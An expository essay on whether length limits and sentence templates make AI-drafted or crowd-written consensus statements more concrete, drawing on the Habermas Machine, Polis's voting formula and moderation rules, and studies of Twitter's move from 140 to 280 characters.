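# Length limits and concreteness templates for AI-drafted consensus statements

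## Why votes favour vague statements, and what a rule about form can change

A consensus statement is a short text that nearly everyone in a group can accept, even though they disagree about much else. Governments, researchers and AI companies collect such statements by putting many short candidates to a vote. Participants agree with, disagree with, pass over, rate or rank each candidate. People used to write the candidates themselves. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do part of that work by summarising what participants have written, merging similar proposals, and rewording proposals so that more people will accept them.

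When people vote on wording, a vague statement can beat a proposal that a city could carry out, because hardly anyone objects to a sentence like "Streets should be safe for everyone". One suggested remedy is a form rule, which constrains how a statement is written but leaves its content open. Examples include a character limit, a required "if ... then" structure, and a field where the writer must name who has to act. Form rules are easy to state, and a computer can check several of them, which probably explains part of their appeal. It is much less clear whether they make statements more concrete or only make vague statements shorter.

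### How a draft-and-vote system works

The Habermas Machine, built by a team led from Google DeepMind, is a well-documented example. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that agreement emerges when rational people deliberate under idealised conditions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reported experiments with 5,734 participants in the United Kingdom.

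A group, typically of five, considers a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member has five minutes to write a private opinion of 10 to 200 words. One language model reads the opinions and drafts many candidate group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts. The system uses these predicted rankings to hold an election, under a voting rule that stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote. The members rate and rank the winning statements, and each writes a critique of the top one. The system uses the critiques to draft a revised set, the members rank again, and they finally choose between the first winner and the revised one. The round takes about 15 minutes.

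Endorsement decides the outcome in this loop when the models are trained, in the simulated election, and in the vote itself. A statement gains from ruling something out only to the extent that voters reward it for doing so.

Participants preferred the machine's statements 56% of the time over those of a human mediator, a group member whom the researchers had trained for the job. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, and length affected all the participants' ratings. Its statements still received higher endorsement when Tessler and colleagues controlled for length. Outside judges also found them clearer and more informative.

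The judges' verdict is some evidence against the fear that optimising for agreement produces vague statements, but it is weaker than it looks. The human mediators earned a bonus for each statement the group preferred, so the judges were comparing two texts that were both written to win the group's approval. A text can also be clear and informative about what five people think without committing anyone to do anything.

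Henrik Skaug Sætra, who works on the philosophy and ethics of technology, raised a related objection in *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM. He asked whether the machine leads people to understand and respect their opponents, or only finds them "a linguistic compromise without addressing the underlying tensions". Tessler and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection, arguing that a group statement need not express a single view and that people may endorse it as a fair record of a disagreement they have decided to live with. That seems right for a statement meant to describe a group, but it helps much less when somebody has to act on the statement.

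### What a detail costs and what an exemption gains

Votes can favour vague statements even when everyone acts in good faith. Suppose everyone accepts a general aim, and each concrete detail added to it is acceptable to 85% of voters. If voters reject the whole statement whenever they find one detail unacceptable, and objections to different details are independent, then support for a statement with *k* details is 0.85 to the power *k*. Support is 85% with one detail, 72% with two, 61% with three, 52% with four and 44% with five. Each detail would pass easily on its own, but a statement with three fails a two-thirds threshold, and a statement with five fails a simple majority.

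Both assumptions are open to question. If the same 15% of voters object to every detail, support stays at 85% whether the statement has one detail or three. If each detail has entirely different objectors, three details reduce support to 55%. Independence gives a figure between these, closer to 55%. The assumption that voters reject a statement over one unacceptable detail is also too strict, because real voters sometimes accept a clause they dislike to get one they want. Relaxing these assumptions changes the size of the effect but not its direction.

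The figures above assume that people vote yes or no on one statement at a time. If people rank statements instead, and the 61% who accept all three details prefer the detailed statement to the vague one, the detailed statement wins head to head. With five details, which only 44% accept, it loses. So a system that ranks statements against each other, as the Habermas Machine does, may leave more room for detail than one that sorts statements by their share of agreement.

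Votes can also favour longer, more detailed statements. Suppose 60% of voters accept a proposal to set a 30 km/h speed limit on every street with a school, and another 25% object only because the limit would also apply at night and in the holidays. Adding "during school hours" wins over that 25% and perhaps loses the support of 5% who wanted the limit all day, so support rises to 80%.

An amount or a funding source adds a commitment that somebody can dislike, whereas a condition or an exemption removes a commitment in the cases where people disliked it. Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe a platform where users try to draft policies with the highest predicted support. In their example, a user might find that adding state-specific considerations to a minimum-wage proposal moves several opponents towards it. The example illustrates how the interface works and is not a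 measured effect.

A drafter can raise support for a statement by deleting a detail that people object to or by adding the right exemption. Only finding the exemption requires knowing why they object, so a person or model given only a support score will tend to find the deletion first.

Political conflict seems to make laws vaguer in some cases and more detailed in others. VanSickle-Ward (2014), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, analysed more than 250 health and welfare bills that 44 American states passed in the 1990s and 2000s, and interviewed people who made the policies. On prominent and controversial subjects, partisan discord and a diversity of interest groups were associated with vaguer laws, because vague wording let the participants compromise when they disagreed over details. On less prominent subjects the relationship was weaker and sometimes reversed, with conflict producing more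 detail. She also found that political fragmentation drove vagueness more strongly than any shortage of technical expertise or legislative capacity. If something similar holds for consensus statements, a more skilful drafter won't be enough to prevent vagueness.

### Whether voters punish vagueness

All this assumes that voters don't penalise vague wording, but they might. The most direct experimental evidence concerns candidates for office. Tomz and Van Houweling (2009), in *The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity*, surveyed 1,001 American adults in August 2007 on a single issue, the level of government services, with seven positions from a large decrease to a large increase. Respondents gave their own position and then chose between two candidates. The precise candidate took one of the seven positions. In the basic version, the vague candidate promised to increase or decrease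 services without saying by how much. Half the respondents saw candidates with letters for names, and half saw a Democrat and a Republican.

The share of respondents who chose the vague candidate depended heavily on where the two candidates stood:

| Situation | No party labels | Party labels |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all match-ups | 50% | 50% |
| Voter stands midway between the two candidates | 64% | 62% |
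| Precise candidate stands at the centre of the vague candidate's range | 32% | 50% |
| The same, and the voter stands there too | 25% | 40% |

On average, then, vagueness did not reduce a candidate's support. A second comparison used the same person's choices when one candidate went from precise to vague and nothing else changed. The vague version gained 0.8 percentage points without party labels, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 2.1 points with them. Real candidates are often this vague. The two researchers coded 429 statements about tax from the 2008 presidential campaign debates, and 41% spanned three of the seven positions, the same width as the vague platforms in the experiment.

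The third row of the table is the closest match to a drafter's choice of whether to change "increase services" to "increase services by a medium amount". Without party labels, two-thirds of respondents preferred the precise version. That is a penalty for vagueness, although Tomz and Van Houweling warn that respondents may have read an implied criticism into a pair of candidates who differed in nothing else. Respondents saw both versions side by side. On many platforms, voters see each statement alone, and they may not penalise vague wording there.

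People who said they prefer to avoid risks were about 9 percentage points less likely to choose the vague candidate when there were no party labels. People who were extremely sure of their own position showed a gap of the same size, though its margin of error just reached zero. Vague wording also lets friendly readers fill in what they hope for. With party labels, voters placed a vague candidate of their own party about a third of a scale step closer to themselves than the platform warranted, but did not place vague opponents much further away.

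Later work is less favourable to vagueness. Elizabeth Simas's *Medicare for All, Some, or None?* used a survey experiment to test the effect of Kamala Harris's unclear health-care position in the 2020 primary campaign. The unclear position gave Harris little or no advantage over two leading Democratic rivals, and it hurt her against Elizabeth Warren among some respondents. Findings about candidates also apply imperfectly to statements, since a voter may value a politician's freedom to adapt later. The safest conclusion is that voters don't reliably punish vague wording, so a process meant to produce concrete statements can't rely on the vote to ensure concreteness.

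### Brevity, abstraction, ambiguity and specificity

Complaints about vague statements run together several properties that a form rule may affect separately.

| Property | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Brevity | The text has few words or characters. | "Slow the traffic." |
| Abstraction | The wording stays at the level of general values or aims and leaves the particular cases open. | "The city should put people before cars." |
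| Ambiguity | Different readers take the wording to mean different things. | "Keep heavy vehicles off School Road." |
| Specificity | The statement commits to particular actions, amounts, actors or conditions, so that it rules things out. | "Set a 30 km/h limit on every street with a school." |

"Slow the traffic" and "Ban cars on Sundays" are about equally short, but only the second is specific enough for a driver to follow. Abstraction also differs from ambiguity. Readers can agree on what it means to put people before cars without knowing what that implies for a given junction. In the example about heavy vehicles, the action is definite, but some readers will count a delivery van as heavy and others only lorries. Even the specific statement is somewhat ambiguous, since a school's gate and address may be on different streets.

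The political scientists use the words differently. In the title of Tomz and Van Houweling's paper, "ambiguity" means imprecision, or giving a range where a point was possible. In the table's terms this is low specificity rather than ambiguity, since nobody in their experiment misunderstood the word "increase".

### The form rules and how filler defeats them

Eight rules cover most of what designers have tried or proposed. A length cap sets a maximum number of characters or words for one statement, and a length floor sets a minimum. A word budget fixes the total length of a set of statements, which the writer divides among them. Some processes allow only one idea per statement, and Polis, an online platform for mapping opinion, combines this rule with a cap of 140 characters. The other four rules are templates, which are fixed sentence patterns with blanks for the writer to fill. A template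 may prescribe the opening words, or it may include a blank for a condition, a context or an actor.

An empty statement can satisfy any of these rules. Here is one idea, safer streets near schools, written once with real content and once with filler, meaning words that satisfy the rule without making the statement more specific.

| Rule | With content | With filler |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of 60 characters | "Set a 30 km/h limit on every street with a school." | "Make the streets around our schools safer for everyone." |
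| Floor of 20 words | "The city should set a 30 km/h limit on every street with a school and enforce it with cameras from September." | "The city should work with all those concerned to make sure that the streets around our schools become safer places for everyone." |
| Budget of 20 words for two statements | "Set a 30 km/h limit on every street with a school." "Pay crossing guards at primary schools." | "Make the streets around our schools safer for everyone." "Give children's safety the priority it deserves." |
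| One idea per statement | "The speed limit outside schools should be 30 km/h." | "Road safety matters." |
| Fixed opening, "The city should ..." | "The city should set a 30 km/h limit outside schools." | "The city should do more for road safety." |
| Required condition, "If ..., then ..." | "If a street has a school on it, then its speed limit should be 30 km/h." | "If a street is unsafe, then the city should take suitable action." |
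| Named context | "On streets with a school, between 7 and 9 a.m., drivers should keep to 30 km/h." | "In situations where children may be at risk, drivers should adjust their speed." |
| Named actor | "The city's roads department should set a 30 km/h limit outside schools." | "The relevant authorities should improve safety outside schools." |

In the first row, the filler is the longer of the two, at 55 characters against 50. A length cap excludes long statements whether they are vague or precise, and it sets no minimum of content for the ones it lets through. It can make writers choose what to drop, but their choice depends on their aim. A writer who wants to inform will cut the padding, while one who wants votes has a reason to cut the details, since by the arithmetic above details reduce support.

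Writers can meet a minimum length with padding as easily as with detail. A word budget shared across statements discourages padding, because extra words in one statement leave fewer for the others, but a writer can still fill the whole budget with generalities.

Requiring one idea per statement changes the level of support more than the wording. A package of three details with 61% support becomes three statements with 85% support each, and voters judge each detail separately. The drawback is that nobody votes on the combination. If voters would accept a speed limit only with its exemption for nights and holidays, a platform that separates the two removes what made the limit acceptable.

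Templates address the problem more directly, because naming an actor or a condition is part of what makes a statement specific. But a template only ensures that the slot is filled. "The relevant authorities" fills an actor slot without naming anyone. "If a street is unsafe" fills a condition slot but leaves the whole dispute to whoever decides what counts as unsafe. A program that looks for the words "if" and "then" will pass both versions in the table. A slot has the more modest benefit of making evasion easier to spot. A reader can quickly notice "the relevant authorities" where a name belongs, but may miss the evasion in a sentence with no actor at all. This helps only if a person or model reads what is in the slot and has the power to send it back.

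### How to tell whether a statement is concrete

If length and grammar don't settle the matter, researchers need another measure. Ravi and colleagues score specificity on a scale from 0 to 3, which they adapted and abridged from VanSickle-Ward's coding of statutes:

- 0 is for pure aspiration with which anyone could agree, such as "We should make the economy better".
- 1 is for a direction without parameters, such as "Minimum wage should be raised".
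- 2 is for at least one concrete parameter, such as a number, a threshold or a defined condition: "Raise the minimum wage to $15".
- 3 is for several parameters, often dependent on one another, as when a proposal names a wage, the tax that will fund it and stipends for small businesses.

The scorer distinguishes a 2 from a 3 by whether the statement explains how the policy will be carried out: who pays, who enforces it, or when it phases in. The reasons for a policy are scored separately, so a badly argued proposal can still score high on specificity.

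The scale confirms that length and specificity are different things. One example of a statement that scores 3, about the wage, the tax and the stipends, takes only 83 characters in its original wording, well within Polis's limit. Another, which combines local wage levels with subsidies for small firms and help with student debt, runs to about 240 characters and would be excluded. Tomz and Van Houweling's vague candidates, who gave a direction but no amount, would mostly score 1 and their precise candidates 2. Their experiment therefore covers only the step from 1 to 2, and doesn't show how voters treat the pure aspiration at 0.

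Scorers can apply the scale consistently, at least on easy material. Ravi and colleagues compared human scores with those of Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, and obtained a Cohen's kappa of 0.90 for specificity, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The comparison used the same 12 statements on which the two human coders had refined their instructions, so agreement on new statements would probably be lower. A single scale for all subjects is more convenient than VanSickle-Ward's separate coding schemes for mental-health laws, savings-account laws and her California bills, but it is no doubt cruder.

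The scale's definition of a 2 also accepts an "if-else statement" as a concrete parameter, so a scorer in a hurry could give a 2 to "If a street is unsafe, then the city should take suitable action". A template that requires a condition would then raise the statements' measured specificity while changing only their grammar. Anyone who uses the scale to test a template has to decide beforehand that a condition counts only if it picks out some cases and leaves out others.

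Word-concreteness ratings avoid the need for a scorer. Psychologists ask large numbers of people to rate single words by how directly they refer to something the senses can perceive, so "street" rates high and "fairness" low. A program then averages the ratings over a text, which is quick and useful for comparing thousands of statements. But the average measures only vocabulary, so a statement can score well without committing anyone to anything. This method would give a high score to "Children, parents and teachers use our streets and pavements", which proposes nothing, and a low score to "The annual increase must not exceed inflation", which binds whoever sets the increase.

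A more demanding test is to have people use the statement. Several judges separately review the same ten road plans and say which ones violate it. If they disagree, the statement is ambiguous, or so abstract that each judge had to supply a standard. This test comes closest to what matters when someone will later apply the wording, as with a statute or a written rule for an AI system. Agreement alone isn't enough, because the judges may well all agree that no plan violates "The city should take road safety into account." So the test should measure both how often the judges agree and how many plans the statement excludes. If the judges are copies of one language model, their rate of agreement needs careful interpretation, since they may agree because they share a habit of reading that the public doesn't.

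## Polis: 140 characters and one idea per statement

Polis is an open-source web platform that collects short statements from a large group and maps who agrees with whom. Its developers began work in 2012, and the Computational Democracy Project, a US non-profit, now runs it. Civic groups and officials in Taiwan used it to prepare rules for Uber, and Anthropic later used it to gather public statements about how an AI system should behave. Polis has two rules for statements, a 140-character limit and one idea each, and a published formula for consensus, so one can work out what happens to a vague statement at each stage.

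### The rules and the reasons for them

An organiser opens a conversation with a question and a few seed statements, which give the first participants something to vote on. Each participant sees one statement at a time and clicks agree, disagree or pass. Anyone whose view is missing can add a statement, which must be under 140 characters according to the Computational Democracy Project's *Participants* page. Nobody can reply to a statement, so a participant who dislikes one detail has to vote on the text as it stands or write a competing version.

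Moderators enforce the rules that a character counter can't check. The Computational Democracy Project's *Moderation* guide advises them to reject spam, duplicates and statements with more than one idea. It also advises them to split a statement with two ideas and submit each part separately.

*Moderating Democratic Discourse with LLMs* (Bhatia and Sukthankar, 2024) reports that moderators rejected 289 of 896 statements in a conversation about life in Bowling Green, Kentucky, whose data researchers later used to test the PROSE drafting system. In the 2015 Taiwanese conversation about Uber, about 100 people wrote nearly 200 statements, and 98 remained after moderation. *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) explains that moderators removed statements that were unclear, irrelevant or already covered. Rejecting unclear statements reduces ambiguity, but it doesn't exclude clear platitudes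 such as "We need better traffic management", the project's own example of a statement that a moderator has accepted.

The same example shows a risk in removing duplicates. Once that statement is in, the project advises moderators to reject "Traffic management has been really bad". A careless moderator might also reject a later proposal to retime the lights on one particular road, thinking that traffic management is already covered. The project tells moderators to keep both statements when they differ subtly in meaning, and the University of Melbourne's *Polis conversation moderation* page has a similar exception. These exceptions protect the specific proposal only if the moderator notices the difference.

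Polis adopted these rules more for the sake of voting than wording. It limits each statement to one idea because otherwise nobody can tell which part a participant agreed with. *Motivation* explains that Polis dropped threads and direct replies so that people could join at any time without facing a tangle of earlier comments. Without replies, the votes also form a simple table, with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, which software can analyse easily.

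Colin Megill, one of the founders, gave another reason in a 2022 interview that Connor (2026) analyses in *Computing consensus*. He argued that most people on social media read without writing, because writing means summarising what came before and adding a new thought. Voting takes almost no effort, he said, so it can involve everyone. Consistent with this, the Computational Democracy Project's *FAQ* reports about ten voters for every person who writes a statement. Connor notes that 140 characters was the length of a tweet when the platform was built.

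### What each rule removes

The 140-character cap and the one-idea rule both shorten statements, but they remove different things. A Polis conversation about Seattle's $15 minimum wage helps show what the cap cuts, because it contains comments well over 140 characters. The limit can't have applied there in its present form. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) reproduces two of these long comments.

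One of them is 228 characters long. The writer first demands that no business, large or small, pay less than a livable wage, then asks why anyone should subsidise businesses that depend on low pay, and adds that a business with a good product should manage. The first sentence alone takes 91 characters, so a 140-character limit would have left room for the demand but not for most of the argument. In the other comment, which is 243 characters long, the writer predicts that customers will pay more, concedes that some won't mind, and worries that others will go out less. Cutting it to 140 would keep the prediction but remove most of what the writer thought about it.

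Neither cut would change the comment's score on the 0 to 3 specificity scale, which ignores reasons. Cutting the reason might still change the votes, since some people accept a rule only when they know why somebody wants it.

Removing an exception or a condition, unlike removing a reason, changes what a statement commits people to. For example, this proposal has 174 characters: "Set a 30 km/h limit on every street with a school during school hours, except for emergency vehicles, because drivers often fail to see children crossing between parked cars." Cutting the reason shortens it to 101 characters and keeps both the condition and the exception. So 140 characters leave room for a short exception, but seldom for several exceptions and an argument.

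The one-idea rule applies at any length. "Set a 30 km/h limit outside schools. Fine drivers who exceed it." has only 64 characters but contains two proposals. If 55% of voters agree with it, an organiser can't tell whether the other 45% object to the limit, the fines or the combination.

Deciding what counts as one idea is harder than counting characters. The project's example of a statement to split calls for treating opioids as a health emergency rather than a criminal matter, and for imprisoning overprescribing doctors instead of addicts. At 165 characters, it would exceed the 140-character limit anyway. Even after the split, the second half contains two ideas, because a voter may want to keep addicts out of prison without imprisoning doctors.

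Splitting a statement into single ideas can also remove a condition that made an answer possible. In the Polis Exploration group's *Polis experiment lessons*, a participant in a conversation about a technical change to Ethereum, a blockchain network, recommended single-idea statements because they produce fewer passes. The same participant wanted to answer both yes and no to a claim that the change would help developers, because it depended on which layer of the network adopted the change. A short statement that specified the layer would have solved this problem if someone had written one.

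A computer can check the cap perfectly, but the one-idea rule needs judgement. Bhatia and Sukthankar tested whether Mixtral, a language model that newer ones have surpassed, could reproduce human moderators' decisions on five Polis datasets. Its best average F1 score, which combines the share of moderators' rejections it found with the share of its own rejections that were right, was 0.24 out of 1. The score was low partly because the model read each statement separately, so it had little chance of spotting duplicates. A current model that could read the whole list would probably do much better.

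### How Polis scores consensus

Polis calculates consensus from votes, without analysing the text of the statements. It records agreement as 1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. It fills in missing votes with the average vote on each statement, and leaves out participants who voted fewer than seven times. Then it places the participants on a two-dimensional map, with people who voted alike close together, and divides them into two to five opinion groups.

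For each statement, the software estimates how likely a member of each group is to agree, and multiplies the estimates:

**Consensus score = the product, over all opinion groups, of (1 + agrees) / (2 + votes)**

The added 1 and 2 set the estimate to one half when nobody in a group has voted, and they matter little once many people have. Small and colleagues call the result group-aware consensus. Here is how it works with two groups of 100, in which everyone votes on every statement:

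| Statement | Agrees in group A | Agrees in group B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| General aim | 90 | 90 | 0.80 |
| Specific proposal | 80 | 50 | 0.40 |
| The proposal with an exemption that wins over 25 more people in group B | 80 | 75 | 0.59 |

The general aim scores 91/102 × 91/102, or about 0.80. The specific proposal scores 81/102 × 51/102, or about 0.40, which is about half as much, even though 65% of all participants support it.

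This kind of effect is intentional. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* page explains that even one small group united against a statement can keep its score low, which prevents large groups from imposing their will. This is useful when a majority wants to impose a burden on a minority, but the formula can't distinguish a proposal that one group rejects as unjust from one that it rejects as merely inconvenient.

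A very short cap could be counterproductive. In the table, an exemption raises the specific proposal's score from 0.40 to 0.59, so a cap that left no room for exemptions would widen the general aim's lead.

### Whether passing penalises vagueness

Passing seems to penalize vague wording, since voters can pass when they don't know what a statement means. The formula counts a pass as a vote but not as an agreement, so a pass lowers the score as much as a disagreement does. Suppose that in each of two groups of 100, 60 people agree with a technical proposal, 10 disagree and 30 pass. The proposal scores only 0.36, even though six out of seven people who took a side support it. It would score 0.72 if the formula ignored passes.

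Passes also reduce how often people see a statement. The software chooses the next statement partly at random, using weights described by Small and colleagues. To calculate each weight, it multiplies the share of votes that agree, the share that aren't passes, a factor for how strongly the statement separates participants, and a bonus for newness, and squares the result. If the other factors are equal, a general aim with 90% agreement and 5% passes gets about four times the weight of the technical proposal. A divisive proposal regains some weight through the factor for separating participants.

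Whether this rule penalises vagueness depends on why people pass. The Computational Democracy Project's *Comment Routing* page says that frequent passes suggest a statement is unclear, irrelevant or unfocused. It also mentions a debate about whether experts' statements draw passes because of their technical language. If they do, the rule penalises some specific statements. The rule penalises ambiguity and unfamiliar detail but largely misses abstract statements such as "Streets should be safe for everyone", which hardly anyone has a reason to pass on.

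The organiser can't tell from the vote why a participant passed. In *An icon for "pass"?*, an online discussion about the button's design, Polis's developers defended the option as a deliberate catch-all, arguing that it sharpens the meaning of "agree" and "disagree". A Dutch participant there reported that users in a test run were unsure about the third option and weren't inclined to use it. Those users may have agreed with statements they would otherwise have passed on.

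Passing can improve a statement if it prompts somebody to rewrite it. The facilitator's notes in *Facilitating a Polis Conversation* recommend that anyone who passes look for wording they can fully accept or reject, or break the statement into simpler ones. This is sensible, but with ten voters for every writer, most passes won't lead to a new version. The new version doesn't have to be more specific, either. The same notes warn of a tension between abstractions, which help people recognise what they share, and concrete statements, which let them test that common ground against real situations.

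### How specific the winning statements were

The Uber conversation is the best-known example of Polis consensus. After moderation and the seven-vote minimum, 1,238 participants remained, who formed one group for Uber and one against. The Seattle conversation was smaller, with 339 voters and 54 comments, and the average participant voted on fewer than nine of them. The table gives specificity scores, from 0 to 3, for statements with broad support in Taiwan and for the Seattle comments that ranked highest under three measures of consensus.

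The coding is illustrative, with no second coder or reliability check. The first Uber statement paraphrases one that Small and colleagues quote in translation, and the other three follow their summary of what the groups agreed on. Percentages show overall approval in Seattle.

| Conversation | Statement, in paraphrase | Specificity | Reason for the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | The government should respond to Uber by improving the evaluation and supervision of taxis, so that their service is as good. | 1 | It gives a direction but no standard or measure. |
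| Uber | Safety is important. | 0 | Anyone could agree. |
| Uber | Regulation should be fair. | 0 | Each side can supply its own idea of fairness. |
| Uber | Drivers must have liability insurance. | 2 | A driver either has insurance or doesn't. |
| Seattle | No business should pay less than a livable wage (63%). | 1 | The amount is open. |
| Seattle | Customers will have to pay more and may spend less (59%). | 0 | It is a forecast and proposes nothing. |
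| Seattle | Something must be done about income inequality, and this is an imperfect but good start (72%). | 0 | The text names no action. It would score 2 if "this" counts as the $15 wage. |

The insurance requirement is the most useful statement in the table. It imposes a cost, an official can check it, and both groups supported it, so a Polis vote can produce a concrete result. In several other cases, though, the groups agreed only when the question became more general. They disagreed about whether Uber's drivers were safer and whether Uber was already regulated enough, but both considered safety a top priority and wanted fair regulation. The group against Uber rejected the claim that taxi drivers had bad manners, but didn't dispute that taxi service could improve. Small and colleagues present these differences as a strength of open-ended statements, because a poll with fixed questions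 could have missed them. The same examples also show that people may agree on a statement only because it is less specific.

The table can't show that voting favoured vague statements, because participants may have written few specific ones. To test this, a coder would have to score the losing statements too. The table does show that the cap does little to determine how much a statement contains. The taxi statement takes 219 characters in English, but Chinese fits far more meaning into each character, so a 140-character limit is much looser in Taipei than in Seattle. A strict moderator could also have split the taxi statement into two, one about meeting Uber's challenge and one about supervising taxis.

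In Seattle, the comment about higher prices ranked first on Polis's own score, as Blair and colleagues recalculated it, even though only 59% approved of it and it recommends nothing. The score ranks statements against others in the same conversation. It sets no minimum level of support and does not require a statement to propose anything.

The Computational Democracy Project, which makes Polis, has a more hopeful account of how specificity develops. Its *Polis* page quotes Tom Atlee, who says participants study the emerging map of opinion and write new statements that "tend to become more specific and practical" over time. That is plausible, because later writers can see which general aims already have support. Scoring statements for specificity in the order participants submitted them would be an easy test, but Atlee's description includes no such scores.

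### Platforms that ask for something else

Society Speaks, a similar platform, accepts statements of 10 to 280 characters and asks for statements "specific enough to act on". The minimum rules out very little, since even "Safer roads" has 11 characters. Both long Seattle comments would have fit within the higher maximum with their reasons intact. Asking for statements people can act on addresses specificity directly and would rule out the forecast about prices, but a moderator or a model has to judge whether a statement qualifies.

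Small and colleagues describe Make.org as a platform where people make and vote on proposals, and French organisers have used it with hundreds of thousands of participants. Its proposals open with "Il faut", roughly "it is necessary to". This template requires an action, so it would turn a complaint about dangerous streets into a call to do something about them. But the French phrase has no real subject. "Il faut améliorer la sécurité des rues" ("it is necessary to improve street safety") fits the template without specifying who should do what. An opening such as "The city should" at least names an institution.

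The facilitator's notes recommend almost the opposite opening for seed statements, "I feel" or "I believe", because people often know how they feel but freeze when asked what everyone should do. Such openings probably bring in more participants. They also make statements about attitudes easier to write than proposals. The leading Taiwanese statement about taxis begins, in translation, with "I feel like".

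Organisers who use Polis or copy its format can add their own standards. The Millennium Project's *How to use Pol.is* asks for statements that are "specific and testable", with one idea each. Chorus Labs' *Statements and votes* keeps the 140-character limit and asks for "a single, well-defined opinion". However, its example, a call to plant more trees in the neighbourhood, would score only 1 because it gives no number or place.

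Comparing statements across these platforms wouldn't isolate the effect of the cap, because the subjects, participants and moderators also differ. Small and colleagues describe conversations as they ran, and Blair and colleagues reanalyse existing votes, so neither shows how a different limit would have changed the wording. To test this directly, researchers would give all writers the same question, randomly assign them a limit of 140 or 280 characters, and have coders score every statement without knowing which limit applied. Twitter's later move from 140 to 280 characters offers a rough substitute.

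### Criticisms of Polis consensus

Connor, a linguistic anthropologist at Leiden University, argues that Polis changes what consensus means. People usually reach consensus by talking until they settle on something together. Polis instead finds a pattern in their votes on isolated statements, which she says produces "illusions of consensus". One of her examples is Rogier de la Rive Box, the leader of a Dutch civic association, who gave up on Polis after one experiment. He saw no substantive connection between the statements the software identified as consensus.

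He complains that the statements don't cohere, not that they are vague. The one-idea rule is partly responsible, since nobody votes on the combination of statements. A list of very specific statements could also be incoherent.

The Computational Democracy Project didn't respond when Connor contacted it, but it has answered related criticisms in its FAQ. It concedes that a conversation could split evenly on every statement, but says this never seems to happen because some statements always win over a majority or nearly everyone. That answers the charge that there is no agreement to find, but it doesn't show that the agreement is about anything substantial, since a single well-written platitude would produce the same result.

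Small and colleagues' better reply is that Polis produces a map for later stages of a process. In Taiwan, the online voting came first, then face-to-face meetings, then drafting the law. On this view, agreement that fair regulation matters is a starting point, and the people at the meeting supply the details. This defence works only if a later stage has the time and authority to supply them. The makers seem aware of the danger, since the Computational Democracy Project's *Introduction* to its methods guide lists "engineering false consensus" among the subjects it covers.

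Connor's criticism matters more when a language model writes the statements. Polis doesn't currently use language models, but its makers have experimented with Anthropic's Claude on the Bowling Green data. They asked it to sort the comments by topic and summarise them, then use the summaries to write new comments that were likely to win consensus. Participants could vote on these like any others. Connor expects such systems to produce generic statements that are widely acceptable. A model that writes for the highest agreement could easily produce such statements within Polis's limits of 140 characters and one idea each.

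Blair and colleagues criticise the consensus score because it depends on one division of participants into groups. Suppose 60 of 100 people approve of a statement, and the groups have 70 and 30 members. If 60% of each group approve, the basic score, which is the product of the groups' approval rates, is 0.36. If all 30 members of the small group approve but only 30 of the 70 in the large group do, the score rises to 0.43, although the large group is now mostly opposed. When Blair and colleagues applied the Polis method to approval votes from the 2007 French presidential election, the centrist François Bayrou came 11th of 12 candidates, although 47% of voters approved of him. Polis's makers acknowledge that the score can vary considerably with the choice of groups.

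Blair and colleagues instead treat every statement as a possible dividing line between its supporters and its opponents, and measure how well each other statement does with both groups. They also suggest that moderators or language models could rate how substantial each statement is, so that platitudes get less weight. But this weight would apply only when a platitude is used as a dividing line to evaluate other statements. The platitude's own score would still depend on how many people approve of it and how much they disagree about everything else.

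## Twitter's move from 140 to 280 characters

Twitter (now X) had the same 140-character limit as Polis until November 2017, when it doubled the limit to 280 in most languages, though not in Chinese, Japanese or Korean. The change came suddenly, so researchers could compare how people wrote under each limit.

### How many tweets the limit affected

Twitter raised the limit so that users wouldn't have to cram their thoughts into 140 characters. About 9% of English tweets were exactly 140 characters long. To estimate how many tweets the limit had affected, the company's engineers fitted a smooth curve to the lengths of all tweets and counted the tweets in excess of the curve near 140 as shortened to fit. They then extended the curve past the limit and calculated that 274 characters would hold 99% of English tweets.

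*Anticipated versus Actual Effects of Platform Design Change* (Gligorić, Częstochowska and colleagues, 2022) checked this forecast against a 1% sample of tweets from January 2017 to October 2019. Squeezing fell from 18.35% at the old limit to 6.88% at the new one among tweets sent from the website, and from 9.06% to 2.55% among those sent from phones. The forecast had assumed people would keep writing as before, but on the website they began to write longer tweets. The length needed to hold 95% of those tweets rose from an estimated 275 characters to 342. An organiser therefore can't find the right cap for a consultation just by measuring the statements people wrote under the old one.

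Most tweets were well under both limits, and the most common length stayed between 25 and 30 characters. Tweets about work, money, death and religion were the most likely to reach the limit, while those about food, family and leisure rarely did. A length limit probably takes effect more often in a public consultation, where most subjects are serious.

### Which words writers dropped

*How Constraints Affect Content* (Gligorić, Anderson and West, 2018) compared tweets of 136 to 140 characters from just before and just after the change. Before the change, people had probably shortened tweets of that length to fit the limit. Afterwards, such tweets used only about half the space allowed. The study matched 12,000 pairs of tweets by user and 4,000 pairs by hashtag. As a check, it compared 9,000 pairs of tweets of 91 to 100 characters, which neither limit should have affected.

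Most of the differences were in spelling and small words. In the pairs matched by user, squeezed tweets averaged 0.17 abbreviations against 0.13 afterwards, and 0.16 ampersands against 0.11. They also contained "the" and "and" slightly less often. Contractions such as "I'm" fell from 0.53 to 0.44 per tweet after the change, but they fell just as far in the shorter tweets, so the limit probably wasn't the reason. The share of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs was almost the same before the change (56.45%) and after it (56.39%). If the cap had made people pack more content into the same space, that share should have been noticeably higher before the change.

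Twitter's own figures, which 9to5Mac's *280 character limit has made Twitter users more polite* (2018) reported a year later, are consistent with this. Use of "gr8" fell by 36%, use of "great" rose by 32%, and 54% more tweets contained "please".

A Dutch study, *How character limit affects language usage in tweets* (Boot, Tjong Kim Sang and colleagues, 2019), analysed 1.5 million tweets of every length that 109,661 users wrote in the two weeks before and the two weeks after the change. The average number of words per tweet rose by 19.5%, and articles, conjunctions and prepositions made up a larger share of them. Numbers rose by only 7%, from 0.27 to 0.29 per tweet, so they became rarer relative to words. But the count of digits rose by 18%, so the study is weak evidence that users used the extra space for anything other than detail.

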